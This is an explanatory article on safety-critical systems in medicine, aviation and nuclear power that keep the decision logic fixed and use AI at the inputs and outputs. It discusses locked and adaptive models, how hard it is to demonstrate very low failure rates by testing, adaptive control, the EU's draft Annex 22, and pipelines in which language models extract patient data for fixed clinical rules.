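# Fixed decision logic with AI at the inputs and outputs: clinical, aviation and nuclear systems

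## What the machine decides and where the AI sits

Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants depend on software whose mistakes can kill. Over decades, their engineers have learned to trust such software by keeping it simple, writing down its rules and testing it before use. Artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from data is poorly suited to this approach, because training produces a model, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody wrote down the rule it applies. One common response is to use AI only at a system's inputs and outputs, where it turns speech, scans or free-text notes into usable facts and turns results into readable text. A written procedure, a model that has stopped learning, or a person still makes the decision.

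Real systems only partly follow that pattern. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki et al., 2026) counts more than 1,500 medical devices with machine learning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised by June 2026. In devices that analyse images or estimate a patient's risk, the learned model is usually the main component.

### Decision logic and the layer around it

The *decision logic* of a system is the part that turns established facts into a decision, a recommendation or an action. The *input-output layer* consists of the surrounding parts that turn raw material (speech, text, images, signals) into facts for the decision logic, and turn the logic's results into something people can use.

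A reactor protection system is decision logic in its simplest form. Instruments measure quantities such as pressure and temperature, and the logic compares each measurement with a limit that engineers set in advance. When a measurement passes its limit, the system trips the reactor (shuts it down quickly). *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), points out that reactor operators can memorise logic circuits and readily notice when one goes wrong. Few people could memorise a neural network or readily notice its errors.

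In an invented hospital example, a pharmacy rule sets a drug's dose at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and halves it if the patient's kidneys work poorly. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, extracts the patient's weight and kidney function from free-text notes, and the rule computes the dose. The language model might then draft a line of explanation for the nurse.

The AI in this example never picks the dose, but it can still cause a wrong one. Suppose the kidneys are healthy, the notes give a weight of 154 pounds, and the model enters 154 kilograms. The rule works as intended but returns 770 milligrams instead of 350. A simple range check might not catch the error, because some patients do weigh 154 kilograms. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls a wrong value that falls inside the permitted range an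 "inlier", and its example is also a mix-up of units.

Saying that software "decides" is shorthand. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration adopts the principle of treating AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", reasoning that human-sounding language blurs who is responsible. The designer and the maintainer are responsible for what the software does, unless the law assigns that responsibility elsewhere.

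### Automation and autonomy

The joint nuclear paper distinguishes automation from autonomy in a footnote. Automation performs a specific task according to rules that people set beforehand, and the regulators give the reactor protection system as an example. Autonomy is a set of capabilities that lets a system respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. *Procedural automation* means the same as automation in the footnote.

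This definition does not depend on human supervision. A protection system that trips the reactor without human approval is still just automation. A chatbot that drafts suggestions for an engineer may face a new situation with every question, even though a person approves each answer.

Other regulators use the words differently, which causes confusion. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms defines a product as autonomous if it can perform tasks and make decisions without human intervention. Its example is a program that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports with no radiologist involved. EASA reserves "autonomy" for a system that can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. Under EASA's definitions, the X-ray program would count as "advanced automation", since it functions without a person but cannot change its own goal or intended domain of use.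 Whether the program is autonomous under the nuclear definition is arguable, because it depends on whether an X-ray that is new to the model counts as an unanticipated situation.

### Locked, adaptive, deterministic

A *locked model* is a trained model whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change during use. An *adaptive model* keeps learning from new data during use. FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, divides adaptation into two stages. In the learning stage, the algorithm learns how to change its behaviour, for example from new cases added to its training data. In the update stage, the new version goes into use. The same scan could then produce different outputs before and after the update.

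A locked algorithm can be simple or complex. The FDA's 2019 examples are static look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. A one-page dosing table and a neural network with millions of parameters both count as locked, because each applies a fixed function to its inputs.

A system has *deterministic output* if identical inputs always produce identical outputs. The FDA includes this property in its definition of "locked", but freezing a model's parameters doesn't guarantee it. Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so a frozen model may answer the same question in two ways. In the dose example, two runs over the same notes might extract two different weights. The 2025 draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22*, European guidance on AI in medicines manufacturing, therefore says that a model in a critical application should be static and should also have deterministic output.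 Large language models fail the second requirement, and the draft says that manufacturers should not use them in these applications.

Determinism also provides less assurance than it seems to. EASA describes attacks in which a small change to the input produces a large change in the output, and a fully deterministic network can be vulnerable to them. Repeatability helps an engineer reproduce a fault, but it does little to help predict what the model will do with a slightly different image.

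The vocabulary varies by regulator, though the underlying division is much the same.

| Regulator | Model that stays fixed in use | Model that goes on learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | locked | adaptive; continual machine learning |
| EASA | frozen, after offline learning | online learning |
| FAA | learned AI (static) | learning AI (dynamic) |
| PIC/S | static or frozen | dynamic |
| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | static | continuously evolving |

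The FAA avoids "offline" and "online" on purpose, because readers may take "online" to mean connected to the internet.

*Assurance* is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its stated use. For conventional software, much of that work is finding and correcting errors in the requirements, design and code. The amount of evidence a component needs depends on its assurance level, a grade that reflects the harm a failure could cause. This process does not fit learned models well, because engineers cannot trace individual parameters back to requirements. EASA has therefore added a discipline it calls "learning assurance", which covers whether the training data are correct and representative and whether the model performs well on new data.

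### Four arrangements

In the most conservative arrangement, people write the rules and AI works only at the inputs and outputs. The dose rule is an invented example of this. Some of the advice in the joint nuclear paper also fits. The paper suggests pairing AI with the simplest possible technology, so that an unknown failure of the AI cannot cause harm, and letting conventional systems limit what goes into and comes out of the AI component. This advice describes a way of designing systems, and there are few working installations based on it. The three regulators wrote in 2024 that experience with AI in nuclear safety and security applications was limited and that most of the activity was research.

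A locked learned model can also advise a person. Viz.AI Contact, which the FDA authorised in 2018, analyses computed tomography (CT) scans for signs of a possible stroke. Zagoudis (2019) reports that Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, described the product as locked, meaning that only the manufacturer can modify the algorithm and must verify and validate each change by hand. It alerts healthcare providers, according to HIPAA Journal, and a clinician decides what to do next. Fibresolve, a later device that analyses lung scans, also advises.

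Machine learning also helped shape the decision logic of aviation's collision avoidance systems, which instruct pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA reports that the latest standards for these systems, known as ACAS X, use weighted risk models developed through machine learning instead of logic that designers had built scenario by scenario. This is a change for an industry with a reputation for writing such logic by hand.

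When a locked learned model acts, its output takes effect without anyone having to approve it. The best-known case is IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes), which Gottlieb also called locked. The FDA's 2018 authorisation lets it return a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image, though a doctor still treats the disease. Aviation regulators are only now beginning to address such systems. EASA (2026) released draft guidance for comment on applications in which the human user may be remote or absent.

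The last possibility is a model that keeps learning in use, which regulators mostly discuss as a future prospect. The FDA wrote in 2019 that the machine-learning software it had authorised was typically locked, and seven years later Afdideh's group still describes marketed devices as "generally locked". EASA's 2024 guidance excludes online learning, and the FAA regards learning systems as a research topic.

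The PIC/S draft would keep such models out of critical manufacturing applications, though that position may soften. According to *Good manufacturing practice*, its notice of a workshop in June and July 2026, the European Medicines Agency was still considering responses to the draft and asked experts how the guidance could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models.

The closest thing to a working example is an experiment in which Afdideh and colleagues retrained a sepsis-prediction model ten times on growing sets of hospital data and put each new version through an automatic gate before release. The first version caught 72% of sepsis cases. The last version caught 43% after the researchers deliberately fed in a corrupted batch of data, and the gate rejected it. Each version stays fixed until a successor passes the gate, so this is closer to a series of locked models than to one that keeps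 learning while in use.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People who describe these systems as safe often conflate the claim that AI stays out of the decision logic with the claim that the logic does not change itself in service.

The dose rule is consistent with both the claim that AI stays out of decisions and the claim that the decision logic does not change. IDx-DR is consistent only with the second, because a learned model produces the screening result but that model is locked. A model that learned in use would contradict both. The 1,500 authorised medical devices are therefore good evidence that a regulator will accept locked learned models, but they are no evidence that AI stays out of decisions.

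The claim about change is also limited to the decision logic. Suppose the hospital rents its language model from a supplier who replaces it every few months. The doses might change even though the dose rule stays the same, because a different model is supplying the patients' weights.

Whether AI sits inside the decision logic can depend on who is describing the system. One of the FDA's examples of AI in medical devices is an imaging system that provides diagnostic information on skin cancer. To a dermatologist deciding whether to take a biopsy, the classifier's "probably malignant" is one input, along with the patient's history and her own examination. To the engineer who built the classifier, the image is the input and the classifier is the decision logic, because it turns the image into an answer. EASA's breakdown of an AI-based system matches the engineer's view. It places the learned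 model in the middle, with conventional software before and after it, which is the reverse of having AI at the inputs and outputs.

Medical regulators pay close attention to how people use the software's output. The FDA's 2019 paper uses a scale from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, on which software may inform clinical management, drive it, or treat or diagnose. If a manufacturer begins presenting a score as a definitive diagnosis instead of an aid in diagnosis, the software moves up the scale, even if the model is unchanged. For a critical condition, that takes it from risk category III to category IV, the highest. Anyone who says that AI is outside the decision therefore needs to specify whose decision they mean.

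"Procedural automation with AI at the input-output layer" is a description, not a term from any standard. Regulators have their own terms for parts of the idea. The FDA uses "assistive AI" for products that only supply suggestions, information or data to a human decision-maker. PIC/S uses "human-in-the-loop" when a model's output feeds an operator's decision, and the nuclear regulators group such uses under "Insight/Collaboration". The closest official phrase, "non-decisional information automation", comes from the lowest of the AI levels that EASA listed in 2026 and covers AI that gathers and analyses information "without link to decision-making". It does not fit the hospital example, because the weight that the language model extracts is used directly to calculate the dose.

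## Why decision logic may not improve itself in service

Software that corrected its own mistakes would seem safer than software that goes on repeating them. Regulators have nonetheless been wary of it in critical uses, and the case for their caution rests on five premises:

1. A regulator approves one specified version of a system.
2. Test evidence about that version carries over to another only if the thing tested has stayed the same.
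3. Critical systems must fail so rarely that testing alone cannot show that they do.
4. A system that changes itself outruns the people who have to verify it again.
5. The feedback that a system gets in service is rare, late or biased.

The argument supports only the claim that decision logic should not change itself in service. It doesn't support keeping AI out of that logic, because a locked model doesn't change in service either. The premises also vary in strength, and one that is decisive for an autopilot may hardly matter for a program that reads X-rays.

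### What a regulator approves

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that the FAA certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It considers software only as part of a specific function, in a specific aeroplane, for use in a specific context. If the software changes, the FAA's earlier finding does not cover the new version.

Under the PIC/S draft on AI in medicines manufacturing, manufacturers should document any change to the model, the system around it, the process it is used in or the physical objects it inspects, and judge whether to retest the model. They need to fully justify any decision not to retest, and should also have a way to detect unauthorised changes. A model that adjusted its parameters every night would need this review after each update.

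Regulators today generally approve a single version of a product, but legislators could change that. A regulator could instead approve a method of changing the product, and the FDA already approves some updates to medical devices in advance. The main reason for tying approval to a version is the difficulty of gathering evidence about a new one, rather than the current rules.

### How much evidence a low failure rate needs

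The best-known target for critical systems comes from civil aviation and is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this is less extreme than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the target still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

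Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center worked out what it would take to demonstrate such a rate by testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A control program runs repeatedly, often ten or more times a second. Suppose each run has the same small probability p of failing, and the program makes K runs an hour. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt). The product Kp is the failure rate per hour, r, so the chance of n hours without a failure is e^(−rn).

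The amount of testing follows from that expression. Suppose a tester wants to be 99% confident that the true rate is below r. If the rate were r or worse, a clean run of n hours would have a probability of at most e^(−rn), so the tester keeps going until that probability has dropped to 1%. For any confidence C, the number of failure-free hours needed is

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

With C = 0.99 and r = 10⁻⁹ per hour, n comes to 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years on one machine.

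Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli calculate the expected wait for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. A single failure is also weak evidence, and waiting for three would take 342 years, even with 10,000 copies.

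Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result using Bayesian statistics, in which the tester starts from a prior belief and updates it as evidence comes in. If the tester starts with no knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has even odds of failing within the next thousand, and a tester who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. A tester can avoid this only by starting with strong prior beliefs, which would need their own scientific basis.

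These numbers look worse when the software keeps changing. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would fly 30 million hours a year in total. If their control software updated itself every week, each version would collect about 577,000 hours before the next one replaced it. If no failure occurs in those hours, the formula gives the rates below.

| One version stays in use for | Failure-free fleet hours | Failure rate ruled out at 99% confidence |
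|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 577,000 | above 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| 1 year | 30 million | above 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| 10 years | 300 million | above 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| 153 years | 4.6 billion | above 10⁻⁹ per hour |

A week without failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate that is about 8,000 times weaker than the aviation target. That limit would be compatible with about 240 failures a year across the fleet.

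The last row shows that this calculation counts against locked software as well as self-changing software. No aircraft type flies one software version for 153 years, so testing cannot show that locked software meets the target either. Aviation authorities accept it on other grounds. Littlewood and Strigini quote the industry's software guidance of the time, which set no numerical requirement for software errors because its drafters had looked for numerical methods and found none they trusted. The guidance relies instead on good practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini consider insufficient.

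The comparison still favours fixed software, for two reasons. Much of the evidence that authorities accept comes from people reading, analysing and testing one particular program, and that evidence no longer applies once the program rewrites itself. The failure model also assumes that the failure probability, p, stays constant. Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure probability varies over time would need even more testing, because the tester would have to estimate the probability separately for each point in time.

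The premise about low failure rates matters much less where software acts only occasionally. In Butler and Finelli's figures, a test that takes 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second takes 1.32 years for a system with one input a day, if each trial takes a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because few are real-time, but a reactor protection system, which has to act only when something goes wrong, is closer to this case. According to Littlewood and Strigini, UK nuclear guidelines never assumed that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the formula above, about 46,000 simulated demands without a failure would support that figure at 99% confidence. A laboratory could run that many and repeat them for a new version.

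The error rates of many clinical models are even further above the lowest rate that testing can measure. The first version of the sepsis model that Afdideh's group retrained missed 28% of cases. A few thousand patients with confirmed diagnoses are enough to measure an error rate that high, so the objection to letting such a model learn in service has to rest on something other than the limits of testing.

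### What carries over from one version to the next

Structural engineers can test a part under more stress than it will meet in use and infer that it will cope with less, but software testers cannot make the same kind of inference. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and that nobody can assume similar inputs lead to similar outputs. A correction may also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it might be than the old one. They suggest that the only way to gain confidence in a correction is to run the program for a long time without seeing the correction cause a failure.

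A long series of corrections brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Frequent faults show up early, so the rare ones remain. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Eventually a correction is as likely to make such a program worse as to make it better.

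Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the trend instead of waiting for failures. They assumed that each of six experimental programs would keep improving along the line fitted to its early results. Finding just the last bug that kept a program from meeting the aviation-grade target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A system that learns from its own failures has the same problem, since it too must wait for them to happen.

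Earlier evidence can still count after some changes. If an engineer corrects a spelling mistake on a display, most people would still trust the flight controls. Deciding how much trust to keep after a change is difficult, and conservative Bayesian methods offer one family of answers.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim and that their remaining doubt should be treated formally. A conservative calculation assumes the worst about whatever the expert cannot vouch for. If an expert is 99.9% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, the calculation assigns the remaining 0.1% probability to a system that always fails. The overall failure probability is then about 0.0011 per demand, eleven times the expert's figure, and almost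 all of it comes from the doubt.

Assessors can use the same reasoning to carry evidence across an update. Suppose they are 99% sure that this week's version of the fleet's software is no worse than last week's, whose failure rate was negligible. For the remaining 1%, they assume whichever failure rate would do the most damage. A very high rate would almost certainly have caused a failure in 577,000 hours of flying, and a very low rate would do little harm. The worst case is therefore about one failure per 577,000 hours, which gives an expected failure rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour after a week without failures. An expected rate is a different measure from a 99% bound, but the assessors' confidence in the update clearly supports a much lower figure than a week of flying could alone.

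That confidence and the claim that the old version hardly ever failed both need evidence, and a good track record provides less of it than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini give (n + 1) / (n + 2) as the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds after n successes in n attempts, for someone who starts with no prior knowledge. By this formula, after 52 good weekly updates, there is still a 1 in 54 chance that the next one is bad, and only about even odds that the following 52 will all be good. Using the formula also requires telling a good update from a bad one, which nobody can do at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

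Evidence from one version therefore applies best to the next when people can see what a change affects. Littlewood and Strigini accept stepwise improvement on roughly these terms: each step is small, the interactions between parts are simple and well understood, and each version stays in operation long enough to build a convincing record. Retraining a neural network meets none of these conditions by default. It may adjust millions of parameters at once, and no diagram shows which behaviours will change.

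### Why checking takes longer than learning

A model can retrain overnight, but checking it takes longer. Bloomfield and Rushby say that checking aircraft software consists mainly of code reviews, static analysis (examining a program without running it) and testing. They call these methods quite elementary, and also slow and expensive.

For learned models, test data are often the bottleneck. Under the PIC/S draft, manufacturers should keep test data away from the staff who train the model, record how often they have used each set, and verify the labels, perhaps with several independent experts. Recording use matters because a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tries fifty versions on the same thousand images and keeps the best, that version may simply suit those images. A model that changed every week would need a steady supply of new cases with expert labels.

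Suppose that checking a version takes three months and a new version appears every week. The version in use would be about thirteen versions ahead of the last verified one. The operator could avoid this by holding each update until its checks finish, which would allow about four updates a year. The system would then be a series of locked models, as in the sepsis experiment, and would no longer change itself in service.

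Slow checking is therefore a reason to delay the release of what a system has learned, but not a reason to forbid the learning. The argument also depends on the state of technology, and it would be much weaker if checks took minutes or if one check could cover every future version in advance.

### What a system can learn from in service

Useful feedback is also rare. If the software in the fleet of 10,000 aircraft met the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the whole fleet would see one failure in about 33 years. That would leave almost nothing to learn from except near misses and small errors, and learning to avoid small errors may not make a model better at avoiding disasters.

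Errors are more common in medicine, but the correct diagnosis is often confirmed late or never. A program that misses a skin cancer may get no correction until the patient returns months later, possibly to another hospital. If doctors biopsy only the lesions that the program flags, the cancers it misses leave no record of a mistake. Successful treatment can also distort the record. When a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis, the alarm looks false in the data, and a model that learned from that data would become less likely to sound the alarm in similar cases.

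Human approval doesn't necessarily correct such feedback. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug manufacturer's tool that read reports of production problems and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review showed that the tool had rated every problem from one site as medium or low, although some should have been high. Its developers had trained it on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool gave reports a low score when they lacked words such as "sterile".

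If the tool had learned from those approvals, each one would have reinforced the error. The mistake became visible only when someone looked at several months of results together. The company responded by requiring a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

Some machines do get immediate, plentiful and accurate feedback. A heating controller, for example, continuously measures the gap between the actual and desired temperature. Engineers have built self-adjusting controllers for such systems for decades, and their success is among the strongest objections to a blanket ban on logic that changes itself in service.

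### Adaptive control

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, because its designers do not know exactly how the machine it controls will behave. In a simple case, the controller should bring an error x to zero. Without correction, the error changes at the rate ax, where a is an unknown constant, and it grows exponentially if a is positive. The controller adds a correction of −kx, so the error changes at the rate (a − k)x. The error shrinks if k is larger than a, but because a is unknown, the designers do not know how large k must be.

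The solution is to let k grow for as long as an error remains, at the rate gx², where g is a positive constant that the designer picks. To show that this works, the engineer defines a quantity that combines the error with the distance between k and a safe value:

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)² / 2g

Differentiating V and substituting the two rates gives (a − k)x² + (k − a − 1)x², which simplifies to −x². V can therefore never increase, so the error and k both stay bounded, and the error must converge to zero. The engineer does not need to know a, and the proof covers every value k can take as it adapts.

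This controller changes itself in service, but nobody has to verify it again, because the engineer has already verified every version it can become. It is a counterexample to the premise that a self-changing system must become something nobody has verified. The difference that matters for safety is whether anyone has verified everything the system can turn into. The controller could also be described as unchanging, since people wrote the rule for updating k, the rule stays fixed, and k is just a stored number. A defender of the premise might use that description to reject the counterexample, but it would fit a neural network that learns in service equally well, because the network also has a fixed training rule acting on stored numbers.

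The proof holds only under its assumptions. If a technician connects the actuator backwards, the correction increases the error, k grows faster and the system diverges. Because x² is never negative, k can never decrease, so constant sensor noise slowly raises it. Real actuators respond with a delay, and once k is large enough, a delayed correction makes the system oscillate out of control. Engineers can cap k and switch off adaptation when the error is small, but they then need a new proof for the modified design. Littlewood and Strigini observe that any proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the product itself may differ.

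The stability proof for the controller in this example does not extend to a model that detects tumours. The controller adjusts one number with a known role, and a sensor can measure the error. The model has millions of adjustable numbers whose individual roles nobody has specified, and no sensor measures how wrong its answer is.

### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in enough detail for a small, trusted program to check every step. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems became able to write long proofs of this kind in days or weeks. These systems need not be trustworthy, because the theorem holds if the checker accepts the proof.

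An AI system could therefore propose a change to the decision logic together with a proof that the new version still has a required safety property. A fixed checker would install the change if the proof passed and discard it otherwise. Each version would have its own complete evidence for that property, without relying on evidence from the previous version, so verification could keep pace with the changes.

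In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but judged that no such problems existed yet. Researchers have since proved the correctness of the seL4 operating-system kernel and most of the CompCert C compiler. Littlewood and Strigini listed mistakes within proofs as one of two problems with the approach, but such mistakes are now a minor concern when a machine checks the proof.

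Their other problem, the gap between the formal description and the real world, remains. For the invented dose rule in the hospital example, a proof could establish that no version of the rule ever returns more than 5 milligrams per kilogram of recorded weight. The proof would still hold for the patient whose weight in pounds was recorded as kilograms, because it is about recorded weight, but that patient would get more than twice the correct dose.

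Aviation's accident record suggests that most of the danger comes from this gap. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that software met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the software-related failures to the requirements themselves. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Its developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. Faster proofs would speed up verification, which is already the step that works best.

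Verification has a good record, but partly because people do it slowly, for programs that seldom change. If a system changed its own software every week, verification could become the weak point, and automatic proof would then be valuable.

Engineers can prove a property only if they can state it exactly, as in "never exceed this pressure". They cannot do this for "notice every tumour", because no formula defines what a tumour looks like in an image. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers can use this difference. They can surround a component that has only weak assurance with a guard, a simpler part with strong assurance that checks the component's behaviour while it runs. The limits in a reactor protection system work this way. A component inside such limits could keep learning but could not cross them, provided the sensors work and the limits are right.

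The case against letting a system change itself in service is therefore weakest where people can state the safety property exactly, measure the relevant facts reliably, and either prove that each new version has the property or enforce it with a fixed guard. The case is strongest for models that interpret images, speech or text, because both the safety property and the feedback are inexact.

### The written exclusions

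Existing rules make a coarser distinction than this. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, part 3 of the standard, which covers software, lists AI as not recommended above SIL 1 and is neutral on it at SIL 1.

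The summary is broader than the entry in the 2010 edition, which concerns AI for fault correction, meaning software that works out a response to faults while the system runs. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because a developer may still use the technique if they justify it to the assessor. The entry is relevant to both claims because it discourages a use of AI inside the decision logic and behaviour that nobody specified in advance.

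The failure-rate calculation happens to give the same level, SIL 1, which allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour for a function that operates continuously. The fleet with weekly updates could support a bound of 8 × 10⁻⁶. The match is a coincidence of the example's numbers, but it gives a sense of how much a frequently changing system could demonstrate by experience alone. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes a difficulty with evidence at the top of the scale: part 3 of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but according to part 7, ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with such techniques.

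Standards bodies have begun to reconsider how the 2010 text of IEC 61508 applies to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, includes an annex on how far the standard's software techniques suit AI components, according to the contents list published by Standards Australia. As a technical report, it offers guidance and does not change the requirements of IEC 61508.

Draft Annex 22 goes further than IEC 61508 because it would bar both adaptive models and models with probabilistic outputs from critical applications. Under the PIC/S text, an application is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

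The five premises support the first of these exclusions much better than the second. A frozen language model may vary its answers, but it does not change in service, so testers can run it many times and measure how often it errs. Randomness makes a single test result less informative, but earlier results remain valid evidence about the model.

In its comments on the draft, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objected to both exclusions. It asked regulators to allow dynamic and probabilistic models in critical applications when manufacturers justify them through risk management. It also argued that dividing applications into critical and non-critical is too crude, since risk comes in degrees, and that the draft never defines "direct impact". For generative models it proposed other measurements, such as the Brier score, which measures how closely a model's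 stated probabilities match how often it is right.

ISPE's objection to the two-way split is persuasive, because the evidence a system needs depends on how low its failure rate must be. Its case for models that learn in service is weaker. ISPE appeals mainly to innovation and asks regulators to set out their expectations, but does not show how a manufacturer would re-verify a model that changes during production.

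The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has taken the objections seriously. EMA (2026) reported in notes of a February meeting with industry that it had received about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. By April, officials had finished reviewing the comments. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports from a talk by EMA's Brendan Cuddy that one of the most significant themes was opposition to banning specific technologies outright in the guidance.

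EMA then organised the workshop of 30 June and 1 July to ask whether safeguards could replace the exclusions. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) listed regulatory pathways for adaptive and probabilistic models as the first topic, with a speaker from EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry federation. EMA's questions to the experts closely follow the argument about self-change. It asked how manufacturers should validate adaptive models and how guardrails can stay effective when the model behind them changes. It also asked whether no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough for some critical decisions.

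The final text of Annex 22 has been delayed. GMP Compliance's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the inspectors' work plan was to send it to the European Commission by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027 as the expected publication date. On 4 November 2026, the annex was still a consultation draft with both exclusions in place, according to Pharmaceutical Online.

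## AI around a fixed procedure: how it is built and how it fails

A hospital that wants fixed decision logic still needs something to read its doctors' notes. Language models can do this, and recent experiments have measured how much the fixed rules help and how often the models pass wrong facts to those rules.

### From a patient note to a number

Zhong, Luo and colleagues built a system that follows most of this design (*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, 2026). One of their test notes describes an 87-year-old man who is 163 centimetres tall, weighs 48 kilograms and has a blood creatinine level of 1.4 milligrams per decilitre. The task is to estimate his creatinine clearance, which indicates how well his kidneys filter blood and helps doctors choose drug doses.

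The system starts from a list of *typed fields*. Each field has a name and accepts only one kind of content, such as a number with a unit, a date, a yes or no, or an item from a fixed list. The kidney formula needs sex, age, weight, height and creatinine. A language model reads the note and fills in the fields, and it leaves a measurement blank if the note does not contain it.

Yes-or-no fields can hide missing information. Zhong's group told the model to enter "false" for absent criteria, so "false" for diabetes could mean either that the patient does not have it or that the note never mentions it. The rules would then treat both cases alike. Allowing a third value, "unknown", would let the system stop and ask someone.

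Conventional code checks the fields before any rule uses them. It can convert units, reject a weight of 1,540 kilograms, stop if the creatinine level is missing, and flag a discharge date that comes before the admission date. The clinical calculator in *LabFactory* (2026) sends inconsistent inputs back to the language model for a second attempt. This is convenient, but the model may then return 154 kilograms, which passes the check even if it is wrong.

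Fields that contain codes need to be checked against the current edition of the coding system. Many hospitals record diagnoses using SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of clinical terms. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports that the Claude Opus and Sonnet models tend to produce realistic codes that don't exist or real codes that are out of date. The check catches both errors, but not a valid code for the wrong disease.

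The fixed rule then does the calculation. For a man, the Cockcroft–Gault formula is:

(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

The code also selects the patient's actual weight for the formula, because 48 kilograms is below the ideal weight for his height. The result is (140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4), or 25.2 millilitres per minute. The language model is not used in this step.

Zhong's system outputs only the number, but other designs use a language model to put the result into words and then check the wording. In *Medi-Gemma* (2026), a clinical decision support system, a component called SafetyVerifier checks the generated text against fixed safety rules before the clinician sees it. A simpler safeguard is to have the model leave a blank in the sentence and let code insert the number, so the model cannot miscopy it.

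The system should also record what is needed to replay the case: the note, the versions of the model and rules, the extracted fields, the result and the final text. If a dose is wrong, an investigator can compare the extracted fields with the note and rerun the rules on those fields to see whether the error came from a misread note or a faulty rule.

### What the fixed rules add

*SymptomWise* (Henry, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to diagnosis. A language model extracts symptoms from free text, a matching step pairs each symptom with the closest entry in an expert-maintained list, and fixed rules rank the possible diseases. The team tested the system on 42 written cases in child neurology that four specialists also diagnosed. The system ranked the specialists' consensus diagnosis first in 30 cases (71%) and in the top five in 37 (88%).

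This is a respectable result on difficult cases, but it is weak evidence for the design. The team did not test a language model alone on the same cases, so it is unclear whether the fixed rules helped. The ranking method is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim that every diagnosis is traceable. The matching step can also introduce errors, because it chooses entries by similarity of meaning and a bad match changes the facts that the rules receive.

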